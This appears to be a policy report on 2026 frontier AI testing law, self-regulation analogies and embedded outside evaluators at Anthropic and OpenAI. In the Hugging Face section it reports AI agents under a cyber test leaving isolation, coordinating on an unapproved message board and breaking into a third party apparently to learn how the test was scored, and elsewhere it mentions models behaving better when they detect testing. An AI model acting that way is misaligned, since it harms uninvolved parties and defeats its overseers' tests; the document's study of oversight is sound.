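SB 53 weakens some of the excuses that developers made in 2025. Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not need a full report yet because it was only a "preview", but under the law a company deploys a model when it lets others use it. To delay the report under this definition, Google would have to argue that the preview was mainly for evaluation. A "substantially modified" model also needs a report, which makes it harder to avoid testing by calling a release a minor update. However, each company's framework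 describes how it decides which modifications are substantial.

SB 53 sets no minimum for testing. A company has to describe its approach to outside assessment, but it can choose to use very little. It can also weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law allows changes like Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the lack of minimum safety measures and argues that an agency should be able to turn the industry's best practices into binding standards. Without a minimum, requiring companies to follow their own frameworks may encourage them to promise less.

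New York's legislature passed a stricter law, the RAISE Act, which required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as closely tracking California's law in many respects. From January 2027 the largest developers will have to publish frameworks and adhere to them, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Unlike California's law, New York's lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write further rules,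 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York could therefore respond to better tests without passing another law.

### Bills in Congress

The federal government may still override both state laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress had not passed a national standard by early December 2026.

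Two members of the House of Representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, have tried to write a federal AI law. Their first draft would have blocked state laws for three years, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced the FRONTIER Act with two more members from each party on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

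The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the bill's tiers. A company is in the top tier if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. It would have to publish a safety framework that met minimum requirements set by a new official in the Department of Commerce. An independent auditor would check each year whether the company had followed its framework. A separate licensed verifier would assess whether the framework and safeguards were adequate. The bill defines them as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks.

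Each of these two checks corresponds to one form of decoupling. The auditor would catch a company that announced tests and did not run them, while the verifier might catch one that ran all its tests but learned nothing useful from them. Neither state law requires anyone to look for the second problem.

If a verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with new evidence. A company that defied an order could pay up to $10 million a day for each violation. The Secretary could issue an order before defending it at a hearing. A law could instead require the government to convince a court before blocking a model. That would protect companies from an official with a political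 grudge, but it could delay action if a dangerous model were already in use.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a verifier would lose its licence if technology made its methods obsolete. Makers of public benchmarks have no such reason to keep them up to date. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the bill because it licenses verifiers instead of putting detailed technical standards into law. Because each company would choose its own verifier, a verifier might be lenient to keep its clients. The bill tries to prevent this with rules on conflicts of interest and an annual government report on the verifiers' independence.

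Other proposals rely less on the industry's customs. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

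| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Duty to test | Who judges the quality of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Evaluate and attack the riskiest models, to the state of the art | European Commission |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Follow one's own framework and report the results | Nobody |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Follow one's own framework | Nobody, unless the new office writes rules on it |
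| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | Follow a framework that meets federal minimums | Licensed verifiers |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Not passed | Submit models for government tests | Department of Energy |

Congress has moved slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will survive the November elections, but says the new Congress could pass a federal standard.

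### Governments that ask for cooperation

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 encouraged red teaming but did not require it. The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines for red teaming, and it required developers of the most powerful models to give the government any red-team results. Companies did not have to publish those results.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google continued to publish system cards, so the order was not their only reason for doing so. Within three months, however, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. The revocation may have made companies more relaxed, but it probably was not the main cause of these omissions, because the order had required private reports to officials and the missing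 documents were public ones.

By 2026 the Trump administration wanted tests as well. A 2 June executive order called for a framework to measure how well advanced models could carry out cyberattacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials finished the framework by their August deadline, weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies. According to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026), the administration was also negotiating voluntary standards for releasing new models.

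Companies can, in theory, decline the cyber tests. Shortly before the framework was finished, Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that outsiders did not know exactly how the reviews would work, which models they would cover or whether they were really voluntary. A company that sells to the government, or hopes to influence its AI policy, may find the tests hard to refuse. In DiMaggio and Powell's terms, this pressure is partly coercive even though no law requires the tests.

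Britain has relied on cooperation since it founded its AI Security Institute in 2023. On 12 October 2026 the institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wanted to work with them on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. Schuett and colleagues had described much the same path in 2023.

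*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. But it warns that this early access is under threat, because the institute has no legal power to demand a model and depends on companies' goodwill. Google, for example, gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it.

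In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, or ensure that a company will act when the institute thinks a model is less safe than the company does. The committee listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to obtain models, verify companies' safety claims and stop a release. It also suggested a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

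The institute may have good reasons not to ask for such powers. Engineers will probably explain a model's weaknesses more freely to a partner than to an inspector who can punish them. The committee itself says that voluntary cooperation made the institute's work possible, and that most of the companies building the most advanced models are American or Chinese, beyond Britain's legal reach. These are reasons to use legal powers sparingly, but they do not solve the problem of a company refusing to share a model.

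### What a court makes of custom

Even without any law on AI testing, a company that tests carelessly may have to defend itself in court, because negligence law requires the care that a reasonable company would take. A natural way to judge that care is to compare it with what other companies do, and the best-known American case on this point involved tugboats.

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed weather reports that would have persuaded a careful captain to take shelter. Although few tug owners supplied radios at the time, the appeals judge Learned Hand held the owner of the tugs liable in 1932. Hand agreed that common practice is usually a fair measure of reasonable care, but wrote that "a whole calling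 may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must make the final decision about what reasonable care requires.

Under the T.J. Hooper rule, an industry's custom is evidence of what due care requires, but not conclusive evidence. Suppose a chatbot helps someone poison a town's water, and the victims sue its developer. If the developer's rivals all test for this danger, the victims can use the rivals' system cards to argue that the developer should have tested too. If the developer tested as thoroughly as its rivals, it has a good defence, but a court could still find that the whole industry tested too little.

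In 1947, in another case about a barge, Hand wrote that a precaution is necessary if it costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. A $2 million test that cut the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5% would prevent $5 million of harm on average. A company that skipped this test would be careless even if every other company skipped it too. But judges seldom have such figures, and nobody can estimate the probability of an AI disaster with much confidence. Courts are therefore likely to rely heavily on custom, which gives companies some control over the standard they have to meet.

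This gives professional norms more force than colleagues' disapproval alone would. It could also make companies cautious about setting themselves high standards, because a plaintiff may later use a published safety framework to show what the company knew it should do. California's suit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, may give judges an early chance to apply these ideas to AI agents.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

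Two older industries also tried to regulate themselves after disasters. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared strict new laws, and by the end of the decade their trade association had started the Responsible Care programme. Members had to accept ten guiding principles and six codes of practice, on subjects such as preventing pollution and handling emergencies. In the programme's early years, no outsider checked whether members followed the codes, and the association did not expel companies that ignored them.

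Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the results of Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 plants owned by roughly 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, comparing each plant's toxic emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business. Members improved no faster than other companies, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. A company could join for the reputation and leave the expensive work to other members.

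Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found that members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants but had substantially fewer accidents. An accident at one chemical plant can damage the whole industry's reputation, as the one at Bhopal did, while a slow leak of pollution usually does not. Companies may therefore have put more effort into preventing accidents, which are more visible, than into reducing pollution.

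The nuclear industry did better. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by the end of the year American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other utilities, inspect every plant about once every two years. INPO grades each plant from 1 to 5 and keeps the grades secret from the public, but utility heads learn one another's results at an annual meeting. A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance costs.

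In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that this worked partly because another accident anywhere might have ruined every nuclear utility. INPO also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could fine a utility or close its plant. Rees describes how peer pressure failed for years at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant whose managers did little about INPO's repeated warnings. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote bluntly to the utility's board about the company's management, and the top executives soon left.

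In the early 1980s a typical American reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2010 the usual number was zero, INPO's president told a presidential commission investigating an oil spill. INPO cannot take all the credit, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. But the improvement is hard to dismiss, and King and Lenox found no comparable improvement among the members of Responsible Care.

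AI companies may be about to try something similar. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, describes it as modelled on the American organisation that oversees stockbrokers. That organisation is private, but the law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join it, and a government agency supervises it. An AI standards body that copied its committees without the legal backing would be closer to Responsible Care.

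AI companies may also find it harder to inspect each other. Most American utilities in the 1980s were monopolies in their own areas, so they lost little by sharing their methods. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector from one company might learn a rival's plans. They also don't all suffer when one of them fails. The "MechaHitler" posts embarrassed xAI, for example, but probably didn't harm OpenAI.

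### What each can do that the other cannot

People who would leave testing to the industry argue mainly that engineers know more than officials and can act faster. Tests go out of date quickly. In less than two years, models went from failing Humanity's Last Exam to answering most of it, so a law that relied on that exam would soon have needed changing. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic made a similar argument to the EU in 2026, saying that industry practices developed alongside government oversight could keep pace while avoiding a "race to the bottom". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomed the White House accord of September 2026 as a step towards self-regulation.

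Companies can weaken voluntary rules as quickly as they improve them. By mid-2026, four leading developers had weakened or dropped promises to pause. Laws take longer to strengthen or weaken, which is an advantage when competition is pushing standards down.

Voluntary rules also do not cover companies that choose not to adopt them. By December 2025, 20 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted only 12 that had published one, the same number as in March. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups told the Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for compulsory, independent audits.

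Companies that already test well have their own reason to want a law, because it stops rivals from undercutting them. The imaginary company in the earlier example lost $10 million for each week it delayed for testing, because rivals were selling while it waited, so it would accept two weeks of delay but not three. If a law made its rivals wait as well, a week might cost it only $4 million, and it would accept six. This helps explain why Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the governor signed it. Anthropic was already publishing a framework and system cards, so the law would require little new from it while making its competitors publish them too.

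In this example, SB 53's compulsory reports could matter more than its penalty. Even if a $1 million fine were certain, the company would not add one more week of testing. But if the reports raised the chance of others noticing a missing test from 30% to 90%, the expected loss of business and staff would rise from $15 million to $45 million, and the company would accept five weeks of delay. So the reports can have a large effect even when fines are small, but only if customers and colleagues care about what companies have to reveal.

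One objection to such laws is that they may lock in today's tests. None of the laws and bills in the table specifies a particular benchmark, and most refer to good practice, so they avoid the most obvious form of this problem. The thresholds that determine which models are covered are more likely to become outdated. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations, so a dangerous model could eventually require fewer than 10²⁶. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise that threshold but not lower it.

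A law can also change why people test. In an experiment that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000, six day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have stopped thinking of lateness as rude and begun to treat it as a service they could buy. Engineers might likewise come to see testing as a legal requirement and do only what the lawyers ask for. There is some sign of this in China, where Ren and colleagues found that testers at companies that wanted only to satisfy the regulator worked through an official list of sensitive terms. Those companies might have tested even less without a regulator, though.

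A list of forbidden words encourages superficial compliance, but other legal provisions may strengthen engineers' own sense of duty. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees who report a serious danger to public safety, and it requires large developers to give them a way to report anonymously. An engineer whose manager hinted that a red team should let the defenders win would have somewhere to report it, if the danger were grave enough. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, but not the contractors and crowdworkers who do much of the red teaming.

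## Outside evaluators inside the companies, July to December 2026

In mid-2026, an outside evaluator in the United States could test an unreleased model only if the developer agreed. California's law required large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but it let them use very few. Because companies gave access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side", said Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published that July.

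Some testers told Axios that the time they had to study a model before its release had shrunk from weeks to days. They often shared one connection to the model with other groups, and the company capped how much they could use it. If four groups equally shared a cap of 1,000 requests a day, for example, each would get 250. A test that makes ten attempts at each of 500 tasks needs at least 5,000 requests, which would take one group 20 days. A group with only five days would have to drop three-quarters of the test.

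Good tests were also becoming expensive to build. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, expected to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments for it. One frontier developer dismissed this problem, telling Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet.

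Evaluators had occasionally received much better access. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper from January 2026, had called for more of it. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and found several new weaknesses. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared their most capable internal models and those models' raw chains of thought, the notes a model writes as it works through a problem. They also explained privately how they used and monitored AI. But each company had to approve any non-public information before METR could publish it.

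### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been communicating on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

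Until then, most outside evaluators had tested models just before release, on the assumption that a model becomes dangerous when the public can use it. In this case, the test itself harmed a company that had no part in it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, concluded that releasing a model to the public was "just no longer the important barrier for harm".

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) sets out the argument in more detail. Outsiders had usually tested the final checkpoint, the version of a model saved at the end of training that a company is about to release. The break-in happened much earlier in development, so no test of the final checkpoint could have caught it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent and what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm.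 An outsider who sees only the model cannot check these procedures. A model that can tell it is being tested may also behave better than usual.

Apollo Research sells evaluations, so it stands to gain if companies accept this argument. But the point about timing is hard to rebut, because if a model can attack another company during its own safety test, even a careful report two days before launch comes too late to prevent the attack.

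### Five promises in two days

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (main passage quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check that the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents, and study both the finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now".

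The heads of four rival companies soon made statements of their own. An open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), links to posts by Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and describes them all as calls for embedding evaluators. The five posts appeared within about 30 hours on 12 and 13 September, with Amodei's first, according to their identification numbers on X, which encode the time of publication.

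This looks like a fast example of Granovetter's threshold model. Anthropic acted without waiting for anyone, and others joined after seeing it act. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Altman's 12 September pledge as a response to Anthropic's. But the same sequence could have occurred if all five men had already been ready to act. The Hugging Face break-in had alarmed the public and the industry, and five companies under the same pressure may act at the same time without influencing each other. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to know what Altman would have done if Amodei had said nothing.

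The model also assumes that joining requires some sacrifice, but a post on X requires very little. A company can have a lower threshold for promising evaluators full access than for granting it. Suppose the first of five companies will do both regardless of the others. The other four will each promise once one company has promised, but will grant full access only once two companies have done so. All five then promise, but only the first grants access, and the other four wait for one another indefinitely. An observer who counted only promises would conclude that the norm was spreading quickly.

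METR's staff started work inside Anthropic on 12 August, a month before the company's pledge, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). As with the White House commitments of 2023, the leading company was partly promising to continue something it already did, so the promise was easier for Anthropic than for a rival starting from nothing.

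Companies also made a weaker promise that month in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they pledged to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A company could plausibly keep this pledge through the kind of testing Chan had complained about in July. A developer that had made both promises could later choose which one to be judged by.

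### What the evaluators asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on 18 September with more than 100 signatures, including those of Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. The signatories welcomed the companies' statements and set out five minimum conditions for taking them seriously.

The first condition is independence. A developer should not own or govern its evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find. Second, developers should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. The third condition is openness about methods, findings and terms. A company may withhold some sensitive information, such as trade secrets, but only for a limited time. Fourth, evaluators need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss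 of funding, if their findings are unflattering. Finally, they should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, and be able to talk to staff privately.

These conditions are more demanding than anything in the commitments of 2023 and 2024, which contained almost nothing about access. The letter also cites AEF-1, the standard for evaluators' independence, as an example of terms that the industry could adopt more widely. METR, SecureBio and the non-profit research laboratory Transluce were early users of the standard, and people from all three signed the letter in a personal capacity. The evaluators were therefore helping to write the rules for their own work, much as developers had done through the Frontier Model Forum. Unlike the developers, they gain from wider access, but they also have some reason to prefer conditions that only existing evaluators can meet.

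On the same day, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, to red-team new models, assess their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) and test safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The arrangement did not fit the first condition. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture was already the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation directly.

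Anthropic conceded that this was the wrong way to fund such work. It said the money should come from a pool or from governments, but that neither source existed yet. That is a fair description of the problem, and waiting for a pool might have taken a long time. But even if a government had paid for the evaluation, Accenture would still have had a conflict of interest, because it had a large commercial relationship to protect.

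### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic published its terms with METR, which come much closer to the letter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can remove information in categories it defined beforehand, but it also decides whether a given fact belongs in one.

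These terms did not fully show how much Anthropic would remove. The first results came on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and looked at internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

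METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. At the low end of that range, a year would bring about 16 months of progress at the old pace, and at the high end it would bring three years. Part of the published evidence was that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

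Readers cannot easily tell which figure to believe, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to disclose the removal, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a report on how a company speeds up its research is unusually useful to its competitors. This may have been the hardest subject to evaluate openly, and if so, later reports on safeguards or monitoring should need fewer cuts. But the subject also matters a great deal to the public, and people outside Anthropic now have to trust METR's judgement on it.

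METR did disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the models of mid-July had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders had rarely been able to contest such a claim before, because they had seen only what the company published. METR based its review on a private version of Anthropic's report and a good deal of other internal data.

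### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October, less than a month after Altman's pledge, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found a "breach of trust", because the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

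The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what permission they had. A company can reasonably punish an employee who passes on secrets carelessly, even to a trusted evaluator. But whichever account is right, the case could affect other employees in much the same way. An engineer who is unsure which conversations with METR the rules allow now has a reason to avoid them all. The whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 would not help much, since it covers reports to officials and certain people inside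 the company, not to outside evaluators.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, each with a separate subject: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They want to know whether models try to undermine the ways people control them. Apollo Research will examine whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has occurred when OpenAI's staff used the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it.

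METR will study OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR and OpenAI also intend to repeat an exercise from earlier in the autumn, in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and found new weaknesses.

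Transluce, which has the shortest assignment, will spend six weeks reviewing some of OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves which of its staff may take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. The two intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

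Goodfire does a different kind of work, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. The Frontier Model Forum had earlier distinguished outsiders who check a company's conclusions from those who lend it expertise, and Goodfire seems mainly to be doing the second. It is still an independent business, though. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

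| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Information in categories it defined beforehand | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models that only OpenAI uses |
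| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether the company removed anything, and whether it mattered | How removals affect the conclusions, and which questions it could not assess | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions |

The most serious restriction on Transluce is that it may not publish results about internal models, because the argument for embedding evaluators began with harm that occurs before release. OpenAI will let Transluce examine at least one internal model, but if Transluce finds that the model deceives its testers, the public will not learn this from its report. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people other than the managers who run the tests will see them.

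Under an unusual rule, Apollo Research cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitor's records and publish that. Without access to the records, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

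The rule protects the company from gossip and misunderstanding. It also gives OpenAI a reason to confirm awkward facts, because readers may assume the worst if it refuses. This works only if employees talk to Apollo Research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI has approved certain employees to do so. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI would therefore learn almost immediately about an engineer who came with a complaint about a manager. Only a few weeks earlier, it had fired three people in a dispute that involved an outside evaluator.

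Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who she said "help you find your blind spots." She also said that none of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages. Embedded staff learn a lot from such messages, including which problems employees worry about.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The first point is only partly right, because although no law or official body has set a standard, the AI Evaluator Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, and Transluce will use AEF-1 to describe the terms it worked under. OpenAI also presented the programme as a way to keep its White House pledge. Mowshowitz finds that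 plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise of employee-level access, which the pilot does not meet.

The agreements are still a large improvement on July, when some testers had a few days and shared one capped connection. Expectations had also risen. Researchers criticised xAI in 2025 for releasing a model with no system card, and by November 2026 they were criticising OpenAI for not letting the outside evaluators in its offices read Slack. However, most of the public complaints came from people who work on AI safety. It is less clear whether engineers who build models thought OpenAI owed its evaluators more.

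### Can an invited evaluator be independent?

On 16 September, before either company had published its terms, Gyges wrote that even full access would not make METR a real check on Anthropic. Gyges argued that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre where some of those employees also have desks. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside, and Gyges suspects that METR could not meet that standard. METR's refusal of payment and its public disagreement with Anthropic in November are some evidence against the charge of bias. METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it does not need Anthropic's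 money. But friendships can affect which questions people ask even when nobody is paying them, and one disagreement about a threshold does not rule this out.

Strict separation would also make evaluators harder to find, because few people know how to assess a frontier model, and many of them have worked at AI companies or know people who do. If METR's staff had to meet the standard of independence expected of accountants, some of the most capable evaluators would probably have to withdraw. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said at a conference in October that reviewers need expertise suited to the system as well as access, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare.

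The strongest objection is that the evaluators lack authority. Amodei's comparison with banking omits that bank supervisors work for a regulator, so a bank cannot remove them. Anthropic can end METR's access, and METR cannot order it to delay a model. The nuclear industry's own inspectors had the same weakness at Peach Bottom until the regulator closed the plant. Anthropic has partly accepted this criticism. According to EconoTimes, the company aims to propose by 15 December how governments could help fund such evaluators and protect their access and independence.

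In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, wants evaluators to behave like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra thinks people are asking evaluators for the wrong thing, because companies' safety claims are too vague to verify and no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. If evaluators published their evidence, other companies could copy methods that work, and outside scientists could join the argument over standards. Those scientists could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

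Letting readers see the evidence answers much of the worry about METR's friendships, because they then have less need to trust the people who collected it. Cotra thought METR had nearly managed this with the Hugging Face break-in, where a careful reader's interpretation would be "about as good as mine". Six weeks after that post, METR published its assessment of Anthropic with most of the best evidence missing. METR had deeper access for this assessment, but by Cotra's standard readers were less able to check it.

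Evaluators may have to publish less in order to see more, because a company will show them more if it can control what becomes public. METR also works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so each has to trust it not to carry secrets to the other. With that trust, one organisation can inspect competitors who would never let each other in, but its security becomes important. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to some public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

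An evaluator's right to describe the limits of its evaluation helps with this trade-off. Apollo Research calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of its agreement. If a report states that OpenAI refused six requests out of ten, readers can discount its conclusions and critics can ask why. This discourages secrecy without forcing a company to reveal what it is hiding. But readers still can't tell whether the missing evidence would have made the conclusion better or worse, and a company may prefer a few days of criticism to disclosure.

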